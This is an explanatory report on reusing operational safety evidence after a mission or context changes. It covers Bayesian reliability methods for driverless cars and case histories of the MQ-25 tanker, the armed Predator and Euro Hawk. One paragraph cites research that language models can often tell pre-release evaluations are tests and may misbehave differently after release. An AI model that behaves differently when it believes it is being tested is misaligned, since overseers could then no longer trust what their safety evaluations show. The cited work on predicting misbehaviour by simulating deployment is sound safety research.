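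Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to driverless cars. They asked how many miles without a death would show, with 95% confidence, that a car is at least as safe as human drivers, who cause about one death per 100 million miles. A standard calculation gives 275 million miles. Conservative Bayesian inference requires 69 million if the engineers are already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if they are only 10% confident.

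The worst-case prior puts the engineers' 90% probability exactly at the target, the worst rate that still meets it. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to rule out with clean miles.

### The "no worse than" assumption

To carry evidence from one setting to another, the method requires a belief that connects them, usually that the new situation is no worse than the old one. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) studies this belief for software that engineers replace with a version they think is better. The same mathematics applies when the software stays the same and the setting changes.

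Zhao and colleagues (2020) describe a car that has driven 69 million miles in City A without a death and then moves to City B. If the engineers are certain that City B is no worse, the car needs no further testing. If they are 99% sure, it needs another 19 million miles without a death, and if they are 80% sure, it needs 170 million. The last figure is more than the car needed in City A because the engineers have no direct belief about its safety in City B, only a belief about its safety in City A and an uncertain comparison between the cities. If their confidence in the comparison is 10% or less, the worst-case confidence in the car's safety in City B is zero.

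The amount of driving required depends heavily on a judgment that is hard to make precisely. Two reasonable engineers could look at the same traffic data and be 80% and 99% sure, and by these figures one would ask for nine times as much driving as the other.

The newest version of the method is in Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*. Their example is an unchanged vehicle in one city that moves from autumn and winter driving to spring and summer driving. Difficult scenarios fall from 14% of use to 9%. They call the failure rate per scenario *X* and set three constraints:

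- The engineers are 80% confident that the old rate, *X* in winter, is at most 1 in 10,000.
- They are also 80% confident that the new rate, *X* in summer, is at most 1 in 10,000.
- They are 90% confident that the summer rate is no higher than the winter rate.

The engineers want to show that the summer rate is at most 1 in 1,000. Let *a* and *b* be the possible failure rates in winter and summer, and let *m* and *n* be the numbers of clean scenarios in each. For any pair of rates, the probability of a completely clean record is (1 − *a*)ᵐ(1 − *b*)ⁿ. The confidence that a given prior leads to is:

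confidence = E[(1 − *a*)ᵐ(1 − *b*)ⁿ, counting only cases where *b* ≤ 1/1,000] ÷ E[(1 − *a*)ᵐ(1 − *b*)ⁿ]

E stands for the average over the prior. The formula gives the share of the total probability of a clean record that comes from cases where summer driving is safe enough. The method's answer is the lowest share that any prior meeting the three constraints can give.

According to Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter evidence, confidence is 0.844. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to about 0.899, and then it levels off.

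Those confidence figures seem to be too high. The paper omits the proof, and a formula that Salako and colleagues published in 2021 for the same constraints gives about 0.83 and 0.85 from the same inputs. It is possible to check the second figure by hand, using a prior that satisfies all three constraints:

| Possible failure rates | Belief before testing | Belief after 1,000 clean winter and 200 clean summer scenarios |
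|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 in both seasons | 70% | 84.7% |
| Zero in winter, just over 1 in 1,000 in summer | 10% | 11.2% |
| Just over 1 in 1,000 in both seasons | 10% | 4.1% |
| Certain failure in winter, 1 in 10,000 in summer | 10% | 0% |

Summer driving is safe enough only in the first and last rows, so confidence is 84.7%. Since this prior is allowed, the worst case must be below 0.899. The main conclusion still holds, because under the 2021 formula the 1,000 winter scenarios are worth roughly 160 summer ones, which is also a small fraction.

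The table also shows why old evidence stops helping. Clean winter driving is evidence against the vehicle being unsafe in both seasons, but not against it being perfect in winter and unsafe in summer. As the clean winter record grows, that second possibility starts to look more likely, because a very long clean record is more probable for a vehicle that never fails in winter than for one that fails occasionally. Under the 2021 formula, confidence peaks at about 0.86 after some 2,200 winter scenarios and falls to about 0.76 after 10,000.

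More clean driving can reduce confidence, which seems absurd. Salako and colleagues explain that this happens because the constraints never rule out a vehicle that is excellent in the old setting and poor in the new one. Most engineers would consider such a vehicle unlikely, but unless they add that judgment as another constraint and defend it, the method uses the worst case.

### When the new mission is harder

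In the 2026 example, the same system moves from winter to summer, an easier domain, so 90% confidence that summer is no worse seems reasonable. Many changes of use are more like a move from summer to winter, where the engineers would not have that confidence. For example, flying parcels over a town is harder than photographing empty fields, so nobody could honestly claim 90% confidence that it is no worse.

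The frequency-ratio bound still works in this direction if only the mix of scenarios changes. When difficult scenarios rise from 9% to 14% of use, the bound grows by a factor of about 1.6, so most of the evidence remains useful. This holds only if the difficult scenarios are the same kinds as before and have the same failure rates. Neither method helps when a new mission adds new kinds of scenario.

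An engineer who expects the mission to change can prepare by making the tests harder than real use. Salako and colleagues describe weighting tests towards the types of demand that cause the most failures. Real use is then an easier domain than testing, which gives the engineer a good reason for the "no worse" belief. If the tests are also harder than the next mission, the same argument may apply again. Some doubt remains because the engineer might be wrong about which types of demand are difficult.

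Even a well-supported belief that the system will be "no worse" in its new job is only about how often it fails, not how much harm each failure does. Engineers therefore need to decide what counts as a failure in the new job before they reuse the failure count from the old one.

### Whether test scenarios represent real use

For all of these calculations, engineers need to know how often each type of scenario occurs. Before a mission starts, they have to forecast this, and errors about rare types can greatly distort the results. Bishop and Povyakalo give the example of a type of demand that engineers expect once in a million demands but that could occur once in 10,000. In the worst case, the true bound is about 100 times higher than the engineers think.

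*Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of how far a set of tests differs from real use. The measure is half the sum of the absolute differences between each scenario type's share of the tests and its share of real use. It is 0 when the shares match exactly and 1 when the tests and real use have no scenario types in common. Because engineers can only estimate real use from limited data, the method gives a range of values instead of a single number.

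The paper's example sorts 1,600 scenarios by five conditions with two options each, such as clear or adverse weather and day or night, which makes 32 types. The mismatch between the test scenarios and estimated real use is less than 0.5%, but the estimate appears to draw on the same 1,600 scenarios, so a close match is unsurprising. The paper notes that test scenarios and estimates of real use often come from the same data, which can hide biases they share.

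A small overall mismatch can also hide a serious problem with one rare type of scenario. Suppose a type makes up 0.01% of the 150,000 tests, or 15 scenarios, but 0.4% of the new use. If no other type has become more common, the overall mismatch is only 0.39%. But this type is now 40 times as common, so the failure bound grows from 2 in 100,000 to 80 in 100,000. A safety case that reuses old tests should therefore report the largest frequency ratio as well as the overall mismatch.

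Engineers in industry don't seem to have solved this. For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed one expert at each of nine companies working on automated driving, across six countries. They found that important gaps remain in judging whether test evidence is comprehensive and convincing enough. Seven of the nine experts came through the researchers' existing contacts, so the sample may not be typical. But *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) also lists finding representative scenarios as the first challenge in scenario collection. It describes a European project, SUNRISE, that lets users draw test scenarios from several databases through a common interface. Pooling databases should help with rare road conditions, but records of past driving may contain little about a job that no vehicle has done before.

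Zhao and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that a test programme can cover 100% of scenario types while the remaining risk is still unknown. This is because coverage measures which types engineers have tested, not how often each type occurs or how often the system fails in it.

Simulation can supply many more tests of rare types, but they are useful only if the simulator is accurate. In an illustration from the same 2025 paper, a vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, a rate of 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones, a rate of 2.25%. The engineers want to be 95% confident that the two rates are within two percentage points of each other, but the calculation gives only 83%, so the simulator fails the check. The check needs enough failures to compare. A small road sample will usually contain no rare accidents, so a poor simulator could pass because it shows none either. A simulator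 that passed for the old mission needs checking again for the new one, since it may model dry roads accurately but not snow.

Tests of language models have a similar problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Carroll, 2026) argues that most evaluations before release don't represent real use and that models can generally recognise them as tests. Carroll found that simulating deployment gave informative estimates of how often models would misbehave after release, even when the simulations started from public chat data. The estimates still depend on the kind of conversations the simulations start from, so a model with a new group of users would need a new simulation.

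The most direct way to learn the mix of scenarios in a new job is to start it on a small scale. Salako and Muhammad describe earlier work on staged deployment, in which a company limits early use of a driverless vehicle and expands it as the vehicle accumulates trouble-free operation. For the parcel drone, the first stage might be a few daytime routes over the least crowded streets. The operator could then measure how often the link drops in town, which it can't learn from the survey hours, but it would still have no evidence about winter evenings.

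## Programme records: the Navy's strike drone becomes a tanker

The US Navy began research on a carrier-based combat drone in 1999 and changed the drone's mission several times before deciding in 2016 to make it a tanker. Gertler (2015) described the earlier changes for Congress in *History of the Navy UCLASS Program Requirements*.

| Date | Programme | Main job | Where it would fly |
|---|---|---|---|
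| 1999 | N-UCAV | Reconnaissance ahead of crewed attack aircraft | Protected airspace |
| 2003 | J-UCAS, shared with the Air Force | Strike, surveillance, jamming and attacks on air defences | Deep inside denied enemy territory |
| 2006 | N-UCAS | Surveillance, strike and attacks on air defences, from a carrier | High-threat areas |
| 2011 | UCLASS | Surveillance and precision strike | Highly contested airspace |
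| December 2012 | UCLASS, revised | Mainly surveillance, with light strike | Permissive or lightly contested airspace |
| 2016 | CBARS, later the MQ-25 | Refuelling, with some surveillance | Outside enemy airspace |

Airspace is *permissive* when nobody there is likely to shoot the aircraft down, and *contested* or *denied* when an enemy has the missiles and fighters to keep others out.

At first the drone's job got harder. The 1999 drone only had to slip into protected airspace and find targets, because the Navy planned to leave jamming and attacks on air defences to crewed aircraft. At the end of 2002 the Pentagon told the Navy and the Air Force to merge their projects, and the joint drone took on all of those tasks. The joint project ended in 2006, but the Navy kept most of the project's ambitions and also required the drone to fly from a carrier.

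The Navy spent more than $1.4 billion on a demonstration with two Northrop Grumman X-47Bs to find out whether a drone could do that. In 2013 it launched one from a carrier and landed it back on board. UCLASS was meant to apply these lessons to an aircraft for the fleet. Its 2011 requirement called for a "persistent, survivable" aircraft that could watch and strike in heavily defended areas.

In December 2012 the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, the panel of senior officers that approves military requirements, shifted UCLASS towards surveillance in permissive airspace. By 2014 the Navy wanted enough aircraft to keep two patrols going around the clock, with light weapons for any target that turned up. Officials said the design should leave room for harder missions later.

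In January 2014, the Secretary of the Navy listed tanking among the missions that UCLASS might grow into. An admiral had also wanted UCLASS to give other aircraft about 20,000 pounds of fuel and still stay airborne for seven and a half hours, according to The National Interest's *The U.S. Navy's Bold Plan to Unite F-35s With Refueling Drones*. Boeing said it had tanking in mind when it designed its UCLASS entry, as The War Zone's *We Finally See The Wings On Boeing's MQ-25 Drone* reported in 2018. The 2016 decision therefore made a secondary job the main one, which is a smaller change than turning a pure strike aircraft into a tanker.

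### Why the Navy wanted a tanker

Money drove both of the later changes. The Pentagon's director of unmanned warfare said in 2013 that the cut in strike capability was "born of fiscal realities". The oversight council had made affordability the top priority and set a $150 million limit on the aircraft needed for one patrol orbit at 600 nautical miles. When the tanker plan emerged three years later, an official explained it to Breaking Defense (2016) by saying, "We don't have enough money."

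The Navy also had a shortage of fighters. Its F/A-18 Super Hornets refuel one another in flight, which takes up about a third of a carrier's F/A-18 force, according to The Maritime Executive. A drone tanker would return those fighters to combat missions and extend their range. The same budget plan bought more crewed fighters, so the tanker was part of a wider effort to make fuller use of them.

Congress's audit agency, GAO, reported that the Navy had planned to spend over $3 billion on developing UCLASS through fiscal 2022. GAO's *Unmanned Carrier-Based Aircraft System* (2016) attributes the new focus on refuelling to the debate over what the drone was for. The Navy wanted to move quickly, and a vice admiral told USNI News that the money would let competitors start "descoping their projects and submit something fast". This hurry gave an advantage to Boeing, which could reuse an old design.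 It had an airframe in storage and, according to Seapower (2019), was the only competitor with a prototype on hand.

Some members of Congress had objected even to the 2012 version. John McCain, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, wrote to the defence secretary in March 2015. In the letter, which Fox News quoted, he warned that the emphasis on long surveillance flights would produce an aircraft with "serious deficiencies" in survivability and internal weapons capacity. He also asked the Navy to keep using the X-47B, according to Inside Defense.

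The tanker moved even further from what he wanted. DefenceTalk's *UCLASS Becomes Unmanned Tanker As US Navy Offsets Fighter Shortfall* (2016) contrasts it with the stealthy strike aircraft that Congress had been pushing for. A former Predator squadron commander told Aerospace America that drones like UCLASS could have gathered target data in contested airspace for bombers arriving later. These critics worried that the Navy would have too little striking power in a war, and did not argue that a tanker would be dangerous to its own side.

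### What tanking removed and what it added

Breaking Defense reported that the MQ-25 tanker would not be stealthy and would stay out of enemy airspace, though the Navy soon added that it would have a "limited strike" capability. The MQ-25 has two primary requirements, while most large programmes had to meet six, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Navy's Management of the MQ-25 Stingray Program* (2023). It must work with the Navy's carriers and deliver a set amount of fuel.

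A safety argument for the tanker therefore needs much less material on missiles and weapons than one for a strike drone, and in that sense the mission became easier.

Design features can outlast the requirement that produced them. The War Zone noted that Boeing's aircraft kept many stealthy features from UCLASS, even though Boeing was not selling it as stealthy. Its flush engine inlet is probably one of them. Inlets of this kind have a history of airflow problems at steep nose-up angles, such as during a carrier landing. Nothing published suggests that the MQ-25 has had this trouble. Still, designers have much less reason to accept extra risk from the inlet on a tanker than on a strike drone, where it helps the aircraft survive.

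Refuelling other aircraft adds a hazard that surveillance and strike did not have. *Navy Sounds Like It Now Wants The Air Combat Drone* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) reports that in 2006 the Navy wanted a drone that could take fuel in flight, and that the X-47B tests included aerial refuelling. As a tanker, the drone gives fuel instead. A fighter pilot flies up behind it and pushes a probe into a basket at the end of a trailing hose. While connected, the pilot depends on the uncrewed drone to fly steadily. A sudden turn or a whipping hose could damage the fighter.

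This also changes what the drone should do when something fails. A surveillance drone that loses its control link could turn for home at once. A tanker with a fighter on its hose might be safer holding its course until the pilot has disconnected, because turning could cause an accident. The Navy has not published the MQ-25's procedure, but its engineers can't copy one unchanged from a drone that flies alone.

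The new mission also means that a fault that used to be an inconvenience can now endanger someone. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, calls the MQ-25 a "mission and recovery tanker" in its 2023 entry on the programme, *MQ-25 Stingray Carrier Based Unmanned Aerial System (CBUAS)*. A recovery tanker waits near the carrier to refuel returning aircraft that are running short. When a surveillance drone can't take off, the Navy misses some surveillance images, but when a recovery tanker can't pump fuel, a pilot who has missed several landings may have to eject.

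Other hazards stay much the same, because both kinds of drone have to cope with the catapult, the arrested landing and a crowded flight deck. The refuelling pod isn't new either, as the MQ-25 will reportedly carry the same type as Super Hornet tankers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *MQ-25 Stingray* (2026).

The pod's long service might support a proven-in-use argument, since its function and most of the receiving aircraft would be the same. But the Super Hornet has a crew on board, whereas the MQ-25's operator may be many miles away. Air also flows differently around the two aircraft, which could affect the hose. Engineers would need to analyse both differences before relying on the pod's service record.

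An engineer comparing the two missions might be nearly certain that the tanker will meet fewer missiles. That would not justify the "no worse than" assumption, because the old mission did not include refuelling.

### What the prototype's flights could support

Boeing finished its prototype, T1, in 2014 but did not fly it until 19 September 2019, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy's MQ-25 Stingray Completes First Flight* (2026). By then the Navy had chosen the company to build the tanker. T1 was designed for the old mission, but all its flight tests took place after the mission changed. The later dispute was about whether tests of a prototype tanker were good evidence about a production tanker.

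Boeing's programme director told Seapower in April 2019 that T1 was a "very strong representation" of the development aircraft. He planned to fit it with the Super Hornet's refuelling system and a precision landing system and fly it for a "couple hundred" hours, but it ultimately flew for about 125.

During those hours T1 refuelled an E-2D radar aircraft, an F-35C fighter and, in 2021, a Super Hornet, according to Defense One's *Navy's drone refueler notches first flight* (2026). In December 2021 it taxied under its own power on the deck of the carrier USS George H. W. Bush, but it did not take off from the ship or land on it.

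The Navy's 2020 test plan required an operational assessment before the production decision, known as Milestone C. That assessment was to be based on testing up to and including the first sea trials. But Boeing was late in building the aircraft for those tests, and in December 2022 the Navy relaxed the criteria. The decision would instead use an *early* operational assessment based on T1's data from June 2019 to December 2021.

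The test office judged this inadequate. It gave its reasons most fully in its 2025 entry:

- T1 and the development aircraft have significant differences, including their internal structures, fuel systems, communications and network architecture.
- Operators flew T1 from a Boeing ground station, but the fleet will use one built around Lockheed Martin's software.
- The Navy had not intended the T1 tests to inform an operational assessment.
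- The test office had not observed them.

Boeing's description and the test office's objections can both be right, because T1 resembles the later aircraft only in some ways. The Inspector General reported that the two aircraft share features such as the landing gear and engine. The table shows roughly how far T1's record could support claims about the MQ-25.

| Part of the system | T1 compared with the MQ-25 | What T1's tests can support |
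|---|---|---|
| Engine and landing gear | Similar | Claims about how these parts perform under similar loads |
| Refuelling pod | Reportedly the same type | Claims about the hose, if the airflow is similar |
| Internal structure | Different | Little about strength or fatigue |
| Fuel system | Different | That the basic idea works, but little about faults in the new system |
| Communications and network | Different | Little about how often the link fails |
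| Ground station | Boeing's, not the fleet's | Little about operators' mistakes or delayed commands |
| Carrier take-off and landing | Not tested | Nothing |

T1's tests are therefore good evidence that a drone of roughly this shape can refuel a fighter, but much weaker evidence about the fuel system and the control link, two of the parts that matter most when a pilot is flying behind the drone.

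It matters that the flights were not meant as evidence, because a test's purpose affects what people choose to measure, though not how accurate each measurement is. Boeing owned, operated and paid for T1, and the programme aimed to reduce risk in the design. Engineers on such a programme may repeat a manoeuvre that interests them and leave out routine missions that a fleet operator would fly every day. With no independent observers, outsiders would also find it harder to judge how the team handled aborted tests and minor faults.

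The record was also short. Even if T1 had flown all 125 hours without failure, and under the same conditions as the fleet, the rule of thumb would give only 95% confidence that it fails less than once every 42 hours. That is far too weak to support a claim that refuelling is safe. An early assessment is meant to find problems rather than prove reliability, and T1 could serve that purpose well. But the Navy also based a production milestone on the results, and they were not strong enough to support it.

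In its 2024 entry, the test office said an adequate assessment would need aircraft that are not prototypes and flight operations from a carrier. The carrier operations matter even if the aircraft doesn't change, because a carrier's deck moves and has other aircraft parked a few metres from the landing area, unlike a runway in Illinois.

### The argument over when to start production

The Inspector General began auditing the programme in March 2022. The original 2018 schedule had allowed time to test a production-representative aircraft before Milestone C. When delivery of that aircraft slipped, the Navy moved the milestone earlier instead of delaying it, to a date before it expected to receive any of the aircraft.

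In January 2023, about a month before the planned decision, the Inspector General warned the Navy that it might have to make expensive changes to finished aircraft if tests found a fault after production had begun. The final audit in November similarly criticised the Navy's plan to declare *initial operational capability*, the point at which a unit is ready to carry out missions, before the operational tests that would show whether the aircraft was suitable for the job.

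The audit cites the Littoral Combat Ship as a cautionary example. The Navy also declared that ship operational before finishing such tests, and in 2022 GAO reported that the ships still could not demonstrate the capabilities they needed.

Besides T1, the Navy's engineers used a software laboratory, a ground rig for the moving parts and computer simulations as substitutes for testing the real aircraft. But the audit found that the programme had not verified, validated or accredited the simulations. This was serious because engineers used them to predict how the aircraft would behave on a carrier, where T1 had only taxied.

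The Navy replied that the tanker was urgent because it would extend the reach of the carrier's fighters, reduce wear on them, and be a step towards air wings that are 60% uncrewed by 2040. Pentagon rules allow programmes to change the usual order of tests and decisions if they manage the risk. The Navy could also have pointed out that crewed fighters have to keep doing the refuelling during any delay. Some production has to come before the final operational tests, because the first small batch is partly meant to supply aircraft for them.

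These are good reasons to accept some risk, but they don't make T1's data more relevant. A commander can decide that a tanker is needed badly enough to accept weak evidence, but still needs to know how weak that evidence is. According to the audit, the programme's risk documents left out several of the most important risks.

The warning seems to have had some effect. The Navy told the Inspector General that it would not seek production approval in 2023 and was moving to a "more traditional" schedule. But it did not say whether testing would now come before the decisions, so the Inspector General left the recommendations open.

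### Flight tests and production in 2026

The first development aircraft flew for about two hours on 25 April 2026. Operators controlled it from the fleet's type of ground station, according to Naval Aviation News' *MQ-25A Stingray Achieves Successful First Flight, Advances Future of Naval Aviation* (2026). The flight began to close one of the gaps the test office had identified.

The Navy announced production approval 24 days later. *Navy's MQ-25A Stingray secures Milestone C approval* (Lobeda, 2026) quotes the programme manager as saying, "The aircraft is ready, production is ready, and the program is ready." The Navy has not published the evidence behind the decision, so it is unclear how much it relied on T1's data. But the decision came before any flight from a carrier, and therefore before the assessment that the 2020 plan had required.

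The test office approved a new overall test plan in November 2025. It now recommends that the Navy complete an adequate operational assessment before declaring initial operational capability. The Navy still has to collect the evidence, but the evidence will arrive too late to inform the decision the test office originally wanted it for.

In September 2026 the Navy awarded Boeing a $562 million contract for the first three production aircraft, with deliveries starting in 2029, according to Seapower's *Navy Awards First Production Contract for MQ-25A Stingray* (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) lists developmental testing as ending in early 2028 and cybersecurity testing in October 2028. If those dates hold, both kinds of testing will finish before the Navy receives its first production aircraft.

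The early production decision therefore mainly puts money at risk, because refueling behind the aircraft requires a separate flight clearance. The decision could still affect safety indirectly. Once several aircraft are on the production line, managers have a stronger incentive to restrict how pilots use the tanker than to redesign a flawed part.

The later milestone, initial operational capability, could matter more for safety. Defense One reports that the Navy expects to reach it in February 2029, after earlier targets of 2024, 2026 and 2027. The Congressional Research Service says that flight tests will continue until the end of fiscal 2029, in September. The Navy could therefore declare the tanker ready for missions about seven months before the tests end. Some of the remaining tests may be minor, but declaring it ready before they finish would be close to what the Inspector General warned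 against in 2023.

The test team is collecting some of the missing evidence. In October 2026 the crew of USS Ronald Reagan, at sea in the Pacific, controlled an MQ-25 at Boeing's site in Illinois by satellite from more than 2,100 miles away. Seapower's *MQ-25A Remotely Controlled By At-Sea Aircraft Carrier Control Station* (2026) describes the test as one of a series to check procedures, networks and interfaces. The test provides useful evidence about the fleet's control station and satellite link, neither of which T1 used.

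The first MQ-25 is due to go aboard the same carrier in fiscal 2027 for a trial that involves no flying, according to Aviation Today (2026). Shephard's *US Navy's MQ-25 Stingray approaches carrier-integration tests* reports that precision-landing trials and tests in the airspace around a carrier are also still to come.

Even these tests will not cover every later aircraft. GAO found that the programme still had to replace five obsolete components. If a replacement goes into the flight controls or the fuel system, engineers will have to ask how much of the 2026 evidence applies to it, just as the test office asked about T1.

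### What the public record leaves open

The Navy has not published a safety case for the MQ-25, and it may not have written one under that name. The programme's hazard records and flight clearances are not public either, so outsiders can't tell whether engineers wrote a new hazard analysis for the tanker or adapted one from UCLASS. Much of the analysis was probably new, since the Navy ran a new competition and awarded a new contract in 2018. If so, the change of use may have caused fewer problems than it would have for an aircraft already in service, because there was no finished safety argument to invalidate.

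GAO and the Inspector General mainly examined whether the Navy would get a working tanker on time and at a reasonable price. The test office considers safety, but only as part of judging whether the aircraft is effective, suitable and able to survive. Its finding that there are too few data to judge the MQ-25 doesn't mean the aircraft is unsafe.

No public report links an accident to the change from strike drone to tanker. This is only mildly reassuring, because the aircraft has flown little and no squadron has used it on a mission.

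The delays also don't show that changing the job was a mistake. GAO attributes much of the recent delay to trouble building the first test aircraft, including problems with testing the wiring and monitoring vibration. A machinists' strike in 2025 delayed production of the test aircraft by an estimated seven months. Defense One also mentions design problems, poor quality and the pandemic's effects on suppliers. Some of the design problems might come from adapting a UCLASS airframe, but the public reports don't say so. According to GAO, large Pentagon programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, and most of them did not involve turning one kind of aircraft into another. The 11 years from a 2018 contract to a 2029 debut is not unusually slow by comparison.

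It is also hard to say whether T1 saved time overall. Boeing predicted it would save eighteen months, but the programme has since slipped by about five years. Without T1, the programme might have slipped further, because engineers would have found some problems later.

### More jobs for the tanker

The MQ-25 already has a second role, surveillance at sea. The Aviationist reports that the development aircraft has a retractable camera turret, which T1 lacked. Surveillance flights could take the drone to places that tanking flights don't, perhaps close to ships that its operators are trying to identify. A thousand hours of circling near the carrier would therefore be limited evidence about how the drone performs on surveillance flights.

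The Navy is also interested in a carrier strike drone again. At the end of August, it asked companies for ideas for one that could strike in highly contested airspace and carry up to four external weapons of 2,500 pounds each. Newdick and Rogoway suggest that a stealthier version of the MQ-25 might fill part of this role. The Navy has not presented this as its plan, but the airframe's history makes it plausible.

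Such a version would need an argument that it could survive air defences, an argument the tanker's designers could largely leave out. The UCLASS work might help with the shape of the body, but not with the long, slender wings, which The War Zone described as "not stealthy at all". The tanker's flight hours would support claims about the engine and carrier landings, as long as the relevant parts stayed the same and the added weapons did not change the loads too much.

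The control station's use will probably change before the aircraft's. The Navy is developing the station for the MQ-25 but also intends to use it for later carrier drones. Its operators will have learned to manage a tanker that flies predictable patterns so that pilots can find it. With a strike drone, they may have to supervise an armed aircraft that changes course to avoid missiles, possibly while a tanker controlled from the same station is refuelling a fighter.

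## Programme records: surveillance drones given weapons or new airspace

The Navy changed its drone's job before the airframe had flown, while other programmes found new uses for drones that were already flying. The US Air Force put missiles on the Predator, a surveillance drone. Germany tried to bring the Global Hawk, a much larger American surveillance drone, into European airspace, and the US Navy adapted the same design to patrol the sea. Britain developed its Watchkeeper from the Hermes 450, an Israeli surveillance drone.

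A new mission and new airspace both change the physical risk. Changing the certifying authority, the body that decides whether an aircraft may fly, doesn't affect that risk, but the new authority may want evidence that the old one never asked for.

| Drone | Mission | Airspace and weather | Who had to approve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed Predator | From watching to striking | Still war zones | Still the US government |
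| Euro Hawk | Still surveillance, with a new sensor for radio signals | German airspace, shared with airliners | German authorities instead of American ones |
| Triton | Surveillance of ships and coasts | Over the sea, with more risk of ice | The US Navy instead of the Air Force |
| Watchkeeper | Much the same | British weather as well as war zones | British authorities, for permanent service instead of a wartime lease |

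### The Predator gets missiles

The Predator, a remotely piloted drone that first flew in 1994, could stay in the air for 24 hours and send back live video. CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc*, a critical account of American drone programmes, describes how engineers later adapted the Hellfire, a helicopter missile, to fit the Predator and gave the drone a new sensor turret. In February 2001 the Air Force test-fired Hellfires from a Predator over a range in Nevada.

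The operational tests were meant to show whether the Predator could keep an area under continuous watch. The plan, which the Pentagon's test office approved in 1998, called for crews to fly around the clock for two five-day periods, with daily missions and some requests at short notice. That is a reasonable test of a surveillance drone, and it gives some evidence about the engine and the radio link in any role, but none about launching a missile.

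In October 2001 the test office concluded that, even for surveillance, the Predator was "not operationally effective or suitable", meaning roughly that it did not do its job well enough and that units could not depend on it in the field. AccessWDUN (2002) reported that the drone could not take off in rain, snow, ice, fog or frost, and that its cameras were not accurate enough to pinpoint targets. Pictures from 25,000 feet could be patchy, so crews sometimes had to fly as low as 10,000 feet. At that height the slow drone was easy to shoot down, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Little Predator That Could*.

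The next month, a CIA Predator fired Hellfires that helped destroy an al-Qaida leadership compound near Kabul. Predators had already flown in the Kosovo war, so this kind of airspace was not new to them. Almost only the mission changed, and it changed while the evidence about the old mission was negative.

Some of the test office's findings also applied to the armed version, which had the same basic airframe and carried more weight, so there was no reason to expect fewer crashes. AccessWDUN reported in February 2002 that one in eight of the Air Force's Predators had crashed in the previous six months. At that rate, a fleet would lose almost a quarter of its aircraft in a year.

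The finding about target location is harder to apply to the armed mission. When a surveillance crew passes a target's position to someone else, such as a bomber pilot, any error in the coordinates goes with it. A Hellfire of that period followed a laser that the crew could hold on the target, so the coordinates mattered less. The new sensor turret also made the poor test results out of date, because they described different equipment.

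Misreading the picture, however, became much more serious. A crew that mistakes a farmer for a fighter on an armed flight can kill the farmer, whereas on a surveillance flight it would send a wrong report that an analyst might correct.

### Why the Pentagon used it anyway

Defenders of the Predator could cite its combat record. Captain Scott Swanson, an Air Force test pilot who had flown it in combat, told a conference in 2001 that it had completed four combat deployments and offered "great capability to commanders in the field", according to FlightGlobal. It was also the Air Force's only operational drone system, and after the attacks of 11 September there was often no other armed drone available, despite the Predator's flaws.

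The Pentagon also had a general argument for tolerating losses. At an October 2001 briefing, an official called such drones "attritable", according to a transcript published by the Federation of American Scientists. This meant that the military did not intend to lose them on every flight but could accept losing some, especially if it would otherwise lose an aircrew. An Air Force official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that most of the roughly 20 Predators lost by then had gone down over enemy territory.

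This is a good argument about crews and money. A drone that replaces a pilot on a dangerous job can crash often and still reduce American deaths. But the argument defines failure as the loss of an aircraft, which made sense when the drone carried only cameras. Once it carries missiles, some of the worst failures kill people on the ground and leave the drone undamaged, and its low price doesn't make those failures more tolerable.

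Urgency is also a better reason for using the existing aircraft than for buying more. President Bush's 2003 budget asked for $158 million to buy 22 more Predators and upgrade the existing ones. By then there was at least some time to ask which of the test office's findings the upgrades would fix. The office's new director took the need for evidence seriously, writing in the *Director's Introduction* to DOT&E's 2001 annual report that events since 11 September had confirmed the importance of fielding effective and suitable weapons.

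The Predator had entered its war with test results for surveillance but almost none for strikes. The test office eventually examined the strike mission on the Predator's larger successor, the Reaper. DOT&E's *MQ-9 Reaper* (2011) records that after operational tests ended in 2009, the office judged the Reaper suitable, and effective in its "Killer" role. The tests did not assess its "Hunter" role, which involves searching for targets.

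### Euro Hawk: a clean flight record without the paperwork

Germany's problem was almost the reverse, because its drone's job changed little. The armed forces were retiring the Breguet Atlantic, a crewed aircraft that collected radio and radar signals, and wanted a drone to replace it. According to a 2014 paper from the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, the plan was to combine ISIS, a new German sensor, with the Global Hawk, a drone already on the market. In January 2007 the government signed a contract with a joint company set up by the American manufacturer Northrop Grumman and the European firm EADS.

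Euro Hawk would fly at about 15 kilometres, well above airliners, but had to climb and descend through the altitudes they use. According to AIN's *Germany Cancels Euro Hawk UAV Order* (2013), planners chose Schleswig-Jagel in northern Germany as its base partly because it was away from dense air traffic. In safety-case terms, they narrowed the operating context to reduce the chance of a collision. They still had to persuade German authorities that the aircraft was safe enough to fly there routinely.

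To certify the aircraft, the German authorities needed to know how the Americans had designed and tested it. In *Euro Hawk*, Joachim Spatz, who led the liberal FDP's work on the parliamentary inquiry, says that the American partners either could not produce the required documents and proofs or were not allowed to hand them over.

If a stress analysis exists but the US government keeps it secret, the claim that the wing is strong enough may be very well supported, but not for anyone in Germany. If nobody did the analysis to the required standard, the claim lacks support everywhere. A German official can't tell which is the case, and either way somebody has to produce the evidence. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that tests to recreate the missing data would cost hundreds of millions of euros.

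AIN reported that officials said certification and related costs could reach €500 million, while OSW, a Polish research institute, put them at €500 million to €600 million. In the parliamentary debate on the inquiry's report, the Christian Democrat Markus Grübel put certification at €600 million, the same as the price of the four production aircraft. He warned that Germany could spend €1.2 billion and still fail to get approval, according to the Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 17/252* (2013).

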